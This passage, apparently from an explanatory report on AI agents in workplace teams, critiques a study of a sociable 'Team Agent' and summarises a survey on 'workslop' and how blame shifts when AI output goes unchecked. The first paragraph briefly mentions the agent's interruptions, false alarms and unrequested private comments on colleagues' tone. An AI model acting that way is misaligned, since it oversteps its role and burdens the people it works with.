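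The study also lacks a comparison group. Team Agent was both sociable and very active, and no team used a version that was less sociable but just as active, or the reverse. The interruptions, the false alarms and the shared poster would probably have annoyed people just as much if the agent had called itself a tool. The private comments about tone may be an exception, since some participants thought only a human manager should give personal feedback.

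### Poor AI work from human colleagues

Most AI-generated work still reaches a team through a person who used AI as a tool, and people then judge that person. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab studied this in a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees, published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. They defined "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward, and about 40% of respondents said they had received some in the previous month.

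About half of the people who had received workslop saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. Roughly a third said they were less likely to want to work with that person again. The survey asked about the colleague who sent the work rather than an AI teammate, so poor AI output can cause relationship conflict between people even when no AI agent is named or presented as a teammate.

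BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they believe that careless use of AI is expensive. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop, and they could not always know whether AI had produced it. Some may have blamed AI for bad work from colleagues they already disliked. The survey did not compare colleagues who sent workslop with colleagues who sent equally poor work they had written themselves, so it cannot show how much of the lost trust is due to AI.

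When AI is presented as a tool, a person who forwards its report has put their name to it, and colleagues hold them responsible for checking it. When managers review a draft from an "AI employee", the blame for errors falls partly on the agent. If a report arrives directly from an agent with its own account, the recipient may blame the agent, or nobody. The colleague who would otherwise have sent the report also has less reason to read it first, because they no longer risk losing face over its mistakes.
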